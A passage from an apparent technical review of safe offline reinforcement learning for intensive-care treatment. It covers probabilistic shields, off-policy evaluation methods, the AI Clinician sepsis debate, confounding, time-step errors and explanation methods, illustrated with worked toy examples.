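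However, a rule about immediate harm can act too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. A medical equivalent in the toy problem would be a fourth action, giving a large volume of fluid, which never harms a stable patient immediately. Half the time it leaves the patient overloaded with fluid, and even with the best treatment, an overloaded patient has a 30 per cent risk of harm at the next step. A limit on immediate harm allows this action, although it leads to harm within two steps in 15 per cent of cases. Experts who foresee the problem can write a rule about accumulated fluid, as Festor and colleagues did. A shield finds such delayed dangers by calculation, provided its environment model includes them.

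### Ruling out harm altogether

Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning. They write the safety specification in linear temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". Two specifications for the toy problem would be:

- G ¬harm: the patient never comes to harm.
- G (large dose → X ¬large dose): a large dose never follows another large dose.

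An algorithm translates the formula into a small state machine that tracks what is needed to check the rule, such as whether the last dose was large. It then treats safety as a game in which the program picks actions and an opponent picks any outcome the model allows. The shield permits an action only if the program can always avoid breaking the rule afterwards, whatever the opponent does. The shield can either give the policy a list of permitted actions in advance or correct the policy's choice afterwards.

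This game does not use probabilities, so a very rare outcome counts as much as a common one. In the toy problem, every action at low pressure can cause harm, and a stable patient can return to low pressure even if the doctor only waits. The shield would therefore permit no action in any state under the first specification.

### Limiting the risk of harm

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, let actions through if their risk is low enough. The calculation resembles the Bellman equation, with the lowest chance of harm in place of the highest reward. In the notation of Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who also explain shields with decision trees, the risk over the next h steps is

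risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

risk(s, h) = the lowest risk(s, a, h) of any action a

Harm itself has a risk of 1, and every other state has a risk of 0 once no steps remain. Value iteration applies the two lines repeatedly, for one step, then two, and so on. With one step left, the lowest risk in the toy problem is 0.02 at low pressure (small dose) and 0 in the stable state (wait). The two-step risk of a small dose at low pressure is therefore

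0.60 × 0 + 0.38 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.0276.

| State | Action | Risk over one step | Risk over two steps | Shield with a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Wait | 0.10 | 0.114 | Blocks |
| Low | Small dose | 0.02 | 0.0276 | Permits |
| Low | Large dose | 0.10 | 0.101 | Blocks |
| Stable | Wait | 0 | 0.001 | Permits |
| Stable | Small dose | 0.01 | 0.01 | Permits |
| Stable | Large dose | 0.20 | 0.20 | Blocks |

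This shield leaves the best policy from the first toy calculation unchanged, but it alters a short-sighted policy that gives large doses at low pressure. A rule that capped immediate harm at 5 per cent would block the same three actions, so looking ahead has no benefit in this small example, though it would matter for the fluid overload.

The risk limit has to suit the number of steps the shield calculates ahead. Jansen and colleagues note that the chance of a violation is often 1 over unlimited time, and that errors in the model build up over longer horizons. In the toy problem, every action at low pressure exceeds the 5 per cent limit when the horizon is 16 or more steps. But a short horizon can miss dangers that develop slowly. In PAC-MAN, a ten-step shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent in a small maze with one ghost. In the largest maze, with four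 ghosts, the player won no games with or without the shield.

Jansen and colleagues use a relative limit, because in some states every action is dangerous. Their shield permits an action if

δ × risk of the action ≤ lowest risk in that state.

With δ at 0.25, the shield allows any action whose risk is at most four times the lowest risk in that state. At low pressure the cutoff is 0.1104, so the shield allows the large dose, which carries a 10 per cent risk. In the stable state the cutoff is 0.004, so it blocks the small dose, which carries a 1 per cent risk. Allowing the higher risk while blocking the lower one would be hard to defend to a hospital committee.

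An absolute limit avoids this but needs a fallback for states where every action exceeds it. If the limit in the toy problem were 0.02, no action at low pressure would meet it. The shield of Rieder and colleagues then permits only the least risky action, here the small dose. In other settings the fallback can be a fixed action, such as braking or landing. Medicine often has no safe default, and in the toy problem waiting at low pressure is the riskiest option. A doctor should be able to see whether a recommended dose is within the limit or is only the least risky option, because in the second case the doctor may need to call a colleague or consider a treatment the system does not cover.

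### Risk over a whole course of treatment

A limit on each recommendation does not cap the total risk. The toy shield permits a small dose in both states at every step. A patient who starts with low pressure and always gets one has a 7.4 per cent chance of harm over six steps and 23 per cent over 24. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove an upper bound for shields with an absolute limit λ:

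chance of harm over n steps ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

A shield that limits the risk to 5 per cent at each step limits it to 26 per cent over six steps. This bound holds if the course starts in a safe state and never reaches a state where the shield permits no action.

Relative limits do not give even this guarantee. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive version of the relative shield on a simulated power management system. With this shield, a policy trained only for reward reached a bad state 47.9 per cent of the time whether the intended limit was 1, 5 or 20 per cent, the same rate as with no shield. A new shield that takes account of earlier choices reduced the rate to 1.0, 4.7 and 6.2 per cent under those three limits, and still permitted 79 to 87 per cent of the policy's choices.

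Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield of this kind can both guarantee a limit on total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose each patient has an equal chance of going to ward A or ward B. Each ward has one harmless treatment and one that always causes harm, and the limit on total risk is 50 per cent. A policy that uses the harmful treatment on only one ward meets the limit. When a patient is on ward A, the shield has no information about what the policy would do on ward B, so it must either interfere with some safe policies or let some unsafe ones through.

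*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) offers one way round this. Each patient starts with a risk budget, and with every action the policy outputs how much budget to allow in each possible next state. In a toy example, a patient has low pressure, a budget of 5 per cent and two steps to go. A small dose uses 2 points on immediate harm, leaving 3. The 38 per cent of patients who stay at low pressure need a budget of at least 2 per cent each, because no action there is safer. That uses 0.76 points, so the 60 per cent who become stable can have up to 3.7 per cent each, which is enough for another small dose but not for a large one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield permits every policy that is safe under its model and no policy that is unsafe under it. However, two patients with identical readings can get different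 options because of what happened to them earlier, and the system would have to explain this to the doctor.

### A risk that the model leaves out

These proofs hold only for the model. Suppose a tenth of patients with low pressure have a condition that the model leaves out, and a small dose carries an immediate risk of 6 per cent for them. If the risk for the other patients with low pressure is about 1.6 per cent, the average is still 2 per cent, as in the table. The shield therefore calculates a two-step risk of 0.0276 for every patient with low pressure and permits the dose. More records that omit the condition would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

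Now suppose the model did include the condition, and the extra harm came from patients who would otherwise have stayed at low pressure. This group's two-step risks would be 0.142 for waiting, 0.080 for the small dose and 0.103 for the large one. All three exceed the limit, so the shield would fall back on the small dose. The simpler model leads to the same recommendation, but makes the dose appear well within the limit. With the fuller model, the doctor could learn that no option met the limit and look for another treatment.

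### Models estimated from records

Hospitals do not know the true transition probabilities, and a shield that relies on plain counts can repeat the policy's mistakes. After the five lucky large doses to stable patients, both would put the risk at zero. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from fixed records and replace each probability with an interval. The margin on either side of an estimate based on N records is

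√( ln(2/δ) / 2N ),

where δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value. With δ at 0.05, five records give a margin of 0.61. The true risk of the large dose could then be as high as 61 per cent, and a shield that assumes the worst blocks it.

Such caution also blocks good treatments. If 2 per cent of recorded small doses at low pressure led to harm, the top of the interval would take about 2,050 records to fall to 5 per cent. A full model needs more records, because δ has to cover all its transitions together. Galesloot and colleagues note that other statistical methods may give narrower intervals.

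They combined the shield with the minimum-count method of Laroche and colleagues, which copies the doctors' behaviour where records are scarce. The shield also removes unsafe actions from that behaviour before the method copies it. On four benchmarks, including a version of PAC-MAN with 118,000 states, shielded learning did better than unshielded learning with small datasets and about as well with large ones. In PAC-MAN, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better on average than the typical unshielded run. The guarantee requires designers to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and it does not count risk that the patient has already run. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also assume the worst case within the intervals, but their budget limits the total risk with high confidence.

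*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) updates the shield as new data arrive. If an action's risk could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one permits it. The optimistic shield helps a program learn about actions it has rarely tried, but on a hospital ward that would mean experimenting on patients.

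These intervals measure only how far chance could have distorted the counts, so they do not correct for the unrecorded reasons behind doctors' choices. More records would narrow the intervals but would not remove the error those reasons cause.

### When the patient's state is uncertain

A shield can also fail because it looks up the wrong state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) extended shields to programs that observe only part of the true state. A later version, in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025), tracks every state consistent with past actions and observations and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. Designers need to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The number of combinations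 to track grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method splits the problem into parts with their own shields, which made it possible to shield problems about a hundred times larger than before. The method guarantees that unsafe states are never reached, but no shield can guarantee this in the toy problem.

Scarbro and colleagues allow for some risk. They use conformal prediction, which turns a single guess about the state into a set that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. If a toy patient could be either stable or at low pressure, the shield permits only the small dose. When no action suits every state, the system has to hand control back to a person, which is easier for an advisory system than for a self-driving vehicle.

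The 95 per cent holds only if future cases resemble those used for calibration, and a new policy can change which states occur. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, therefore estimate how often the system misreads each state, with an interval around each error rate. They use these intervals to calculate a range of probabilities for the true state. An action is allowed only if its probability of being acceptable is at least a set minimum across that whole range. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and assumes that the transition probabilities are known and that the true error rates lie within the intervals. The second assumption could fail at another hospital with a different monitor. The full method was too slow for their largest models, and a faster, sampling-based version has no guarantee.

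This kind of caution can favour treatment over waiting. In a toy example, a patient has a 90 per cent probability of being stable and otherwise has low blood pressure. Waiting is acceptable only if the patient is stable, so a rule that an action must be acceptable with at least 95 per cent probability excludes waiting and leaves the small dose. Yet the average two-step risk of waiting is 1.2 per cent, within 0.1 percentage points of the risk for the small dose.

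### Blocking advice does not block treatment

In the experiments by Jansen, Heck, Galesloot and their colleagues, software carries out whatever the shield permits, but a doctor can still give a dose that the shield has removed from the screen. To prevent this, a hospital would need a separate control on prescribing or on the infusion pump, with an emergency override.

The doctor's later decisions also affect the risk of advice that passed the shield. A small dose at low pressure has a risk of 0.0276 if the doctor chooses the safest action at the next step. If the doctor instead waits whenever pressure is still low, the two-step risk is 0.02 + 0.38 × 0.10 = 0.058, which is over the limit. Jansen and colleagues mention a stricter calculation that assumes the worst choice at every later step, but warn that it may restrict the program too much. In the toy problem, it would block every action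 in both states. A designer could instead use an estimate of what doctors actually do, similar to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's adherence model.

A mistaken specification or model can also hide the right treatment. Festor and colleagues' rule against the highest vasopressor dose at high blood pressure would remove that dose even for the brain haemorrhage patients who may need it. Or suppose that for some patients with low pressure, a large dose carries an immediate risk of 3 per cent instead of 10. The two-step risk for these patients would be about 3.1 per cent, which is within the limit, but a shield using the average risk across patients would still remove the dose.

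Showing the blocked dose with its estimated risk and the reason for the block would give the doctor a chance to notice the error, but the doctor might also choose a dose that could be dangerous. If the system hides the dose and doctors follow its advice, later records will contain fewer large doses, and the hospital will have less evidence for correcting the model.

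## Can a policy be judged from past records before anyone follows it?

A filter can keep a policy within limits, but it does not measure whether patients would do better if doctors followed the policy's advice. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate this from records of what doctors did. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026, and 45 of them had tested their policies only on historical data. Two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial in people.

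### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. If a course of treatment τ has return G(τ), the value of the new policy is

Σ P_new(τ) × G(τ) = Σ P_old(τ) × [ P_new(τ) ÷ P_old(τ) ] × G(τ)

The right-hand side is an average over courses that the doctors produced, which is what the records contain. The probability of a course multiplies the chance of each action by the chance of each change in the patient's condition. A patient responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it, so the chances of those changes cancel. The weight of a record is therefore

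w = product over all steps of [ new policy's probability of the recorded action ÷ doctors' probability of it ]

This needs no environment model, although researchers usually have to estimate the doctors' probabilities.

Suppose doctors wait or give a small dose with equal probability, and a new policy gives the small dose 80 per cent of the time. Each recorded small dose multiplies the weight by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and each wait multiplies it by 0.4. Five patients each had two treatment steps, with a return of 1 for survival and 0 for death.

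| Patient | Treatment | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small dose, small dose | 2.56 | 1 |
| B | Small dose, wait | 0.64 | 1 |
| C | Wait, small dose | 0.64 | 0 |
| D | Wait, wait | 0.16 | 1 |
| E | Wait, wait | 0.16 | 0 |

Ordinary importance sampling adds the weighted returns and divides by the number of patients, which gives 3.36 ÷ 5 = 0.67. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, explain that this estimate is unbiased but varies widely when the two policies differ or the courses of treatment are long. If patient E had also received two small doses and survived, the estimated survival rate would be an impossible 118 per cent.

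Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead, which gives an estimate of 3.36 ÷ 4.16 = 0.81. The estimate can never exceed 1 here. It is biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as records accumulate.

The doctors' own survival rate was 60 per cent, so the new policy looks much better. But patient A carries 62 per cent of the total weight, and if A had died, the weighted estimate would have been 0.19. The effective sample size measures this dependence on a few records:

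effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw² = 17.3 ÷ 7.42 = 2.3

### How quickly the evidence runs out

Many policies, including the AI Clinician's, always recommend the same action in a given state. For such a policy, a record's weight falls to zero at the first step where the doctor did something else. If the doctor's action matches the recommendation 30 per cent of the time at each of five independent steps, about 24 records in 10,000 (0.3⁵) remain usable. The sepsis records in the AI Clinician's data average 14.4 steps. Even with a 70 per cent match at every step, about 68 records in 10,000 would remain usable after 14 steps.

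High-confidence off-policy evaluation asks whether a pessimistic estimate, instead of the average, beats current practice. For n equally weighted records with returns between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 per cent lower bound:

lower bound = average − √( ln(1/0.05) ÷ 2n )

With 24 records, the second term is 0.25. If 20 of the 24 patients survived, the estimate would be 83 per cent and the lower bound 58 per cent. About 77.5 per cent of patients in the AI Clinician's data survived under their doctors' care, so a policy with this result could be better than the doctors or far worse.

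Bootstrapping usually gives a tighter bound. It draws many new samples from the existing records, repeats the estimate on each and uses a value near the bottom of the range as the bound. However, the new samples cannot contain kinds of patients that the records lack. In the five-patient example, no new sample would include someone who received two small doses and died.

### Estimates from fitted values

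Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying weights over a whole course. It learns the Q-values of the new policy by repeatedly fitting them to

target = r + γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′)

where π is the policy under evaluation. Q-learning would use the best next action, but this method uses the actions the policy would actually choose. The estimate is the average value over patients' first states. Every recorded step contributes, even if the doctor later departed from the policy, so the data go much further.

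The five lucky large doses in the toy problem would distort fitted Q-evaluation just as they distorted training. It would assign a value of 10 in the stable state to a policy that gives stable patients large doses, when the true value is −4.29.

Doubly robust estimators start from a model's prediction and use importance weights to correct its errors. For a single step,

estimate = predicted value of the policy + w × (observed return − predicted return)

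Suppose a model predicts 90 per cent survival after a small dose and 70 per cent after waiting. It then predicts a value of 0.86 for a policy that gives the small dose 80 per cent of the time. If doctors gave the small dose half the time, each record of a small dose gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. If true survival after the small dose is only 80 per cent, the correction averages 0.5 × 1.6 × (0.80 − 0.90) = −0.08, which lowers the estimate to the correct 0.78. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right on average if either the model or the doctors' probabilities are right. For longer courses of treatment, the method applies the correction backwards from the last step. The model and the probabilities come from the same records, so neither can correct for a cause that nobody recorded.

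### The AI Clinician's claimed benefit

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used weighted importance sampling with bootstrapped bounds and reported that their policy's value was on average reliably higher than the doctors'. In a separate database of 80,257 patients from the equipment maker Philips, mortality was lowest where doctors' doses had matched the policy.

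Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that, oddly, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone also scored higher than the doctors in most of the original AI Clinician paper's 500 repetitions.

In an invented example, half of 400 patients are mildly ill, with a 5 per cent risk of death, and half are severely ill, with a 40 per cent risk. A drug does not change the risk of death in either group, but doctors give it to 10 per cent of the mild cases and 90 per cent of the severe ones.

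| Patients | Untreated | Deaths | Treated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 180 | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| Severely ill | 20 | 8 | 180 | 72 |

Overall mortality is 22.5 per cent, but only 8.5 per cent of untreated patients died. An evaluation that ignores severity would therefore show the no-drug policy saving 14 lives per hundred patients. If the state includes severity, each untreated mild case gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.9 and each untreated severe case a weight of 10, and the policy's estimated mortality rises to 22.5 per cent. The 20 untreated severe patients then account for half the total weight, and the effective sample size is 72.

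Jeter and colleagues also objected that the doctors' score includes every patient who died despite good care, while a policy that departs from the doctors in hard cases is not scored on those cases. In the example, suppose a policy copies the doctors for mild cases and gives severe cases a treatment no doctor has tried. All the severe records get a weight of zero, so weighted importance sampling estimates 95 per cent survival. The average weight is 0.5 when it should be close to 1, which is a clear warning, but dividing by the total weight hides it unless researchers report the average separately.

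Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy is based only on the healthiest patients, but denied that their own policy benefits from the same bias. They argued that a policy exploiting this bias would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas theirs recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of the training patients had received the recommended treatment.

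This shows that the policy differs from the no-drug policy, but not that the estimate is accurate. A treatment that 5 per cent of patients received carries a weight of 20, and three such treatments in a row carry a weight of 8,000. In the other 237 states, the recommended action was rarer still. The team also reported that their environment model predicted 22.47 per cent mortality under the doctors' policy, against an actual rate of 22.5 per cent. That test covers the treatments from which they built the model and provides little evidence about the ones the AI Clinician would change.

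The link between dose gaps and survival is also weak evidence because, as with the sedation policies, a large gap between the actual and recommended dose can partly reflect severe illness. The team also acknowledged that they had averaged each patient's gaps, so someone who received a litre of fluid too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. Adding up the absolute gaps gave a different result.

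Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. Its best policy had an estimated value of 40, against 15 to 20 for the doctors, yet it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. The AI Clinician team objected that this was a different model, trained on different patients and judged by one example. They also noted that the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours, probably for reasons outside the data. The example shows that a policy can have a high estimated value and still give advice that looks dangerous, though it proves nothing about the AI Clinician itself.

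Selection could also have inflated the result. The team chose the policy with the highest lower bound from 500 candidates. If one bound in 20 is too high by chance, about 25 of the 500 are, and picking the highest favours those. A test on fresh records, such as the Philips data, can correct for this luck, but not for reasons for treatment that no hospital records. In its reply, the team described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment, and called for prospective tests.

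### Reasons missing from the records

Weighting worked in the 400-patient example only because the state included severity. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), which studies off-policy evaluation in sepsis, says doctors probably relied on information missing from the database. Statisticians call an unrecorded cause of both treatment and outcome a hidden confounder.

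A sensitivity analysis can show how much such a cause might matter. Suppose nobody recorded severity in the example, and the analyst assumes only that each patient's chance of going untreated was between 10 and 90 per cent. Each of the 17 deaths among untreated patients then stands for between 1.1 and 10 patients in the whole group. Mortality under the no-drug policy could be anywhere from 5 to 43 per cent.

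*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) examines one way past records can mislead a policy. Doctors often withdraw vasopressors when they switch from prolonging a dying patient's life to comfort care, and the patient's lactate, a blood marker of shock, may be rising at the time. If the records don't label this change of goal, doctors appear to be responding to worsening shock by lowering doses. A policy that learns this pattern would recommend less support for patients who could still recover, an error Ren and Liao call toxic mimicry.

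One study compared two neural networks trained on sepsis records from MIMIC-III. One imitated the doctors and could see their previous doses. The other could not see previous doses and learned partly through conservative Q-learning. The imitator's doses were much closer to the doctors', with a mean squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742. Its estimated value under fitted Q-evaluation was also slightly higher, at 65.3 against 63.4, though the error margins overlap.

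Ren and Liao then altered patients' data and observed how the recommendations changed:

- **Irrelevant noise.** They added random variation to creatinine, a marker of kidney function. The imitator's doses shifted 2.8 times as much as the other network's.
- **Rising lactate.** They set lactate to 15 levels and left everything else unchanged. The imitator's combined dose of fluid and vasopressor fell by about 15 per cent before partly recovering at the highest levels. The other network's rose steadily, by about 10 per cent.
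- **Falling blood pressure.** They lowered blood pressure alone, then together with a rise in heart rate and lactate. The imitator responded almost identically to both, while the other network raised vasopressor doses faster for the sicker patients.

On newer records from the same Boston hospital, the imitator gave the sicker patients less vasopressor. These tests revealed behaviour that the usual scores did not show, but they measure agreement with treatment guidelines, not survival. Changing lactate alone can produce records that no real patient would have. Because the records do not label comfort care, the experiment cannot confirm that comfort care caused the imitator's behaviour.

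### Agreement with doctors

Many studies score policies by how often they match the doctors' decisions. Wanjari also reports the probability that the policy would have chosen the doctor's action, and interprets a low probability to mean that the action was highly suboptimal according to the policy. It could equally mean that the policy is wrong. A policy that copied current practice exactly would score perfectly on both measures without improving care.

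A policy can also have a high average rate of agreement with doctors but differ from them on the decisions that matter. If it agrees 95 per cent of the time, independently at each step, it disagrees at least once in 51 per cent of 14-step courses of treatment. Reviewers need to know whether those disagreements concern a slightly larger bag of fluid or the withdrawal of a vasopressor from a patient in shock.

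### Success by which measure?

An evaluation can estimate only the return that the designer defined. Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician for rewarding survival alone, because that reward gives no direct signal about how the drugs affect blood pressure. The AI Clinician team replied that improving short-term readings can reduce long-term survival, and that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets. Neither a survival reward nor a blood pressure reward reflects how well survivors recover.

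In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score intensive care stays from their discharge summaries. Scores ran from 1, for a rapid and possibly avoidable death, to 5, for a good recovery. They then trained a reward function to give higher totals to stays with higher scores. The resulting policies were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, with mortality similar to that of policies trained on outcomes alone. These are still associations in historical data, and the scores depend on how doctors describe a stay after they know how it ended.

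Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. They found that the algorithms' performance varied significantly with the evaluation measure and the definition of the MDP, and they criticised the lack of simple baselines in earlier work. The no-drug policy shows why such baselines matter, because its high score exposed a problem that comparing only sophisticated algorithms might have missed.

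### When the clock is wrong

Grouping records into equal time steps can invalidate an evaluation. If researchers average blood pressure and drug doses over the same four hours, the average pressure includes the effect of the drug. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose pressure collapses, then recovers after a vasopressor, all within one step. The grouped record could show the vasopressor being given to someone with normal pressure.

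The usual remedy is to pair each treatment with measurements from the previous step, but this creates another error. Suppose a nurse measures high glucose at 10:10 and raises the insulin rate at 10:24. With hourly steps, the nurse appears to have responded to readings from before 10:00, and the high reading appears to come after the increase.

Frost and colleagues measured how often grouping records into time steps reverses cause and effect, using data from 12,238 intensive care patients on continuous insulin. They found 39,342 cases in which high glucose led to more insulin, after a median of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which low glucose led to less, after a median of 8 minutes. Grouping reversed cause and effect in more than 70 per cent of these pairs, and longer steps made the problem worse. This is roughly what one would expect, since an hourly boundary falls between two events 14 minutes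 apart only 23 per cent of the time. Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose and merged separate insulin decisions.

Frost and colleagues ran their simulated trial on a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies, with gaps of 10 minutes to 2 hours between decisions. A competent but imperfect program played the doctor's role and generated 10 million steps of data. They trained three algorithms (imitation, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning) on the original data and on regrouped versions, with 50 runs for each combination. They tested the policies on six virtual patients who were not in the training data.

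With four-hour steps, imitation and the two Q-learning methods all performed worse than the program that had generated the data. Performance was up to 60 per cent lower than with the original timings. When imitation was trained on grouped data, nearly every simulated stay ended early, with glucose at a dangerous extreme.

On grouped data, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved in the simulator. On the original data, its predictions for the two Q-learning methods were reasonably accurate. Retrospective evaluation can therefore work when the data match the setting in which the policy will run, at least in a simulator without hidden confounding. But a hospital that saw only the grouped-data estimates might have approved a trial of a harmful policy.

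Shorter time steps only partly solve the problem. When Frost and colleagues split each decision into ten-minute pieces, the evaluation stayed fairly accurate, but the policies did worse than those trained on the original timings because they had learned to expect a chance to change the dose every ten minutes. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) reports that one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best overall performance and stability on real records, although that comparison relies on off-policy evaluation.

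A semi-Markov decision process keeps the real intervals. If Δt is the time until the next decision, the learning target becomes

target = rewards during the interval + γ^Δt × value at the next decision

With a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, a decision two hours away has a weight of 0.81. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues had already proposed methods that discount by elapsed time in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022), but few researchers have adopted them. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used regrouped data and only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times. Where a database still contains the original times, researchers can correct this error without collecting data from new patients.

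### Treatments with too few records

Some benchmarks use hospital records to build a simulator in which researchers can test any policy. ICU-Sepsis, built from MIMIC-III, has 713 patient states and 25 treatments. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations had more than 20 records, so its designers had to make assumptions about the outcomes of the rest. By default, a treatment rarely recorded in a given state has the average effect of the well-recorded treatments in that state, while an alternative setting makes every such treatment fatal.

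In the toy problem, five large doses to stable patients would be too few to meet the cutoff. The true risk of harm from such a dose is 20 per cent. The averaging rule would put it at 0.5 per cent, halfway between the risks of waiting and of a small dose, while the fatal rule would put it at 100 per cent.

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) proposes reporting an interval for each policy instead of a single value. The fatal rule gives the lower end, and the averaging rule gives the upper end. This upper end holds only if rare treatments have no hidden benefit over the usual ones. Without that assumption, it is higher. The table shows survival in the benchmark under each rule.

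| Policy | Rare treatments fatal | Rare treatments average | Upper limit with no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only well-recorded treatments | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 0.780 | 0.791 | 0.795 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.762 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Doctors | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random treatment | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

Under the default rule, choosing treatments at random looks almost as good as following the doctors. The doctors' interval is wide because 48 per cent of courses under their policy include at least one rare treatment. Without assumptions about rare treatments, the benchmark cannot show that any policy beats the doctors, because the best policy scores 0.875 and the doctors could score as high as 0.892.

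Alif and colleagues count one policy as certifiably better than another only if its lower limit exceeds the other's upper limit. Among pairs where at least one policy uses rare treatments, 6.6 per cent met this standard without assumptions. The share was 46.3 per cent when they assumed no hidden benefit and 24.9 per cent when they allowed a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit.

In a sepsis simulator with known dynamics, none of the method's 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong when it used the true probabilities for common treatments. About one in ten was wrong when it estimated those probabilities from data, as a real benchmark must. Any confounding in the records of common treatments also carries over into the intervals.

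### What only new data can settle

More records of the same kind can reduce random error and improve estimates for uncommon treatments. To account for comfort care, hospitals would have to record when the goal of treatment changes, and preferably why a doctor chose an unusual dose. Studying the timing of treatment can also require new data. Many hospitals in the Philips database recorded prescriptions but not the actual rate of the infusion pumps. Statistical methods cannot recover the missing doses, so Komorowski and colleagues could not use those hospitals' records.

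A randomised trial gives the most direct evidence about treatments that doctors never give, or give for reasons missing from the records. The trial randomly assigns which patients' doctors see the policy's advice, so any differences between the groups in severity or other unrecorded causes of the outcome should be due to chance. Such trials have to be large. By the standard calculation, detecting a fall in mortality from 22.5 to 20 per cent with 80 per cent power requires about 4,200 patients in each group. If doctors followed the advice only half the time and that halved the benefit, the trial would need about 17,000 in each group.

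## How can a recommendation be explained after the policy is trained?

A trial can measure whether a policy's advice helps patients on average, but a doctor also wants to know why the policy recommended a particular dose. Software can compute a post hoc explanation of a recommendation after training, without changing the policy. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found no agreed definition of explainability in this field and no standard way to evaluate it.

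Surveys also sort the methods differently. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts them by whether they concern the inputs, the states, the training data or the model. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and groups them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. For decision support, sorting methods by the question a user would ask is more practical, because a correct answer to one question can mislead a user who asked another.

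### Which inputs mattered?

Saliency methods score each input by how much the output changes when that input changes. One kind calculates a gradient, the rate at which a Q-value or an action probability responds to a tiny change in an input. Another kind replaces an input and runs the policy again. The result is a heat map for an image or a ranked list of variables for a patient record. Both kinds need only the policy and the case in question, and are fast enough to use at the bedside.

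Importance scores can also miss inputs that matter. Suppose a policy recommends a vasopressor whenever blood pressure is below 65. At a pressure of 50, a tiny change doesn't alter the recommendation, so the gradient is zero even though pressure is the only input the policy uses. Replacing one reading at a time fails when either low pressure or high lactate is enough to trigger treatment. A patient with both gets the same recommendation when either reading is replaced, so both readings score zero.

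Shapley values deal with such overlaps by considering every combination of inputs. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the people who took part. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, treat the inputs as the participants. With n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

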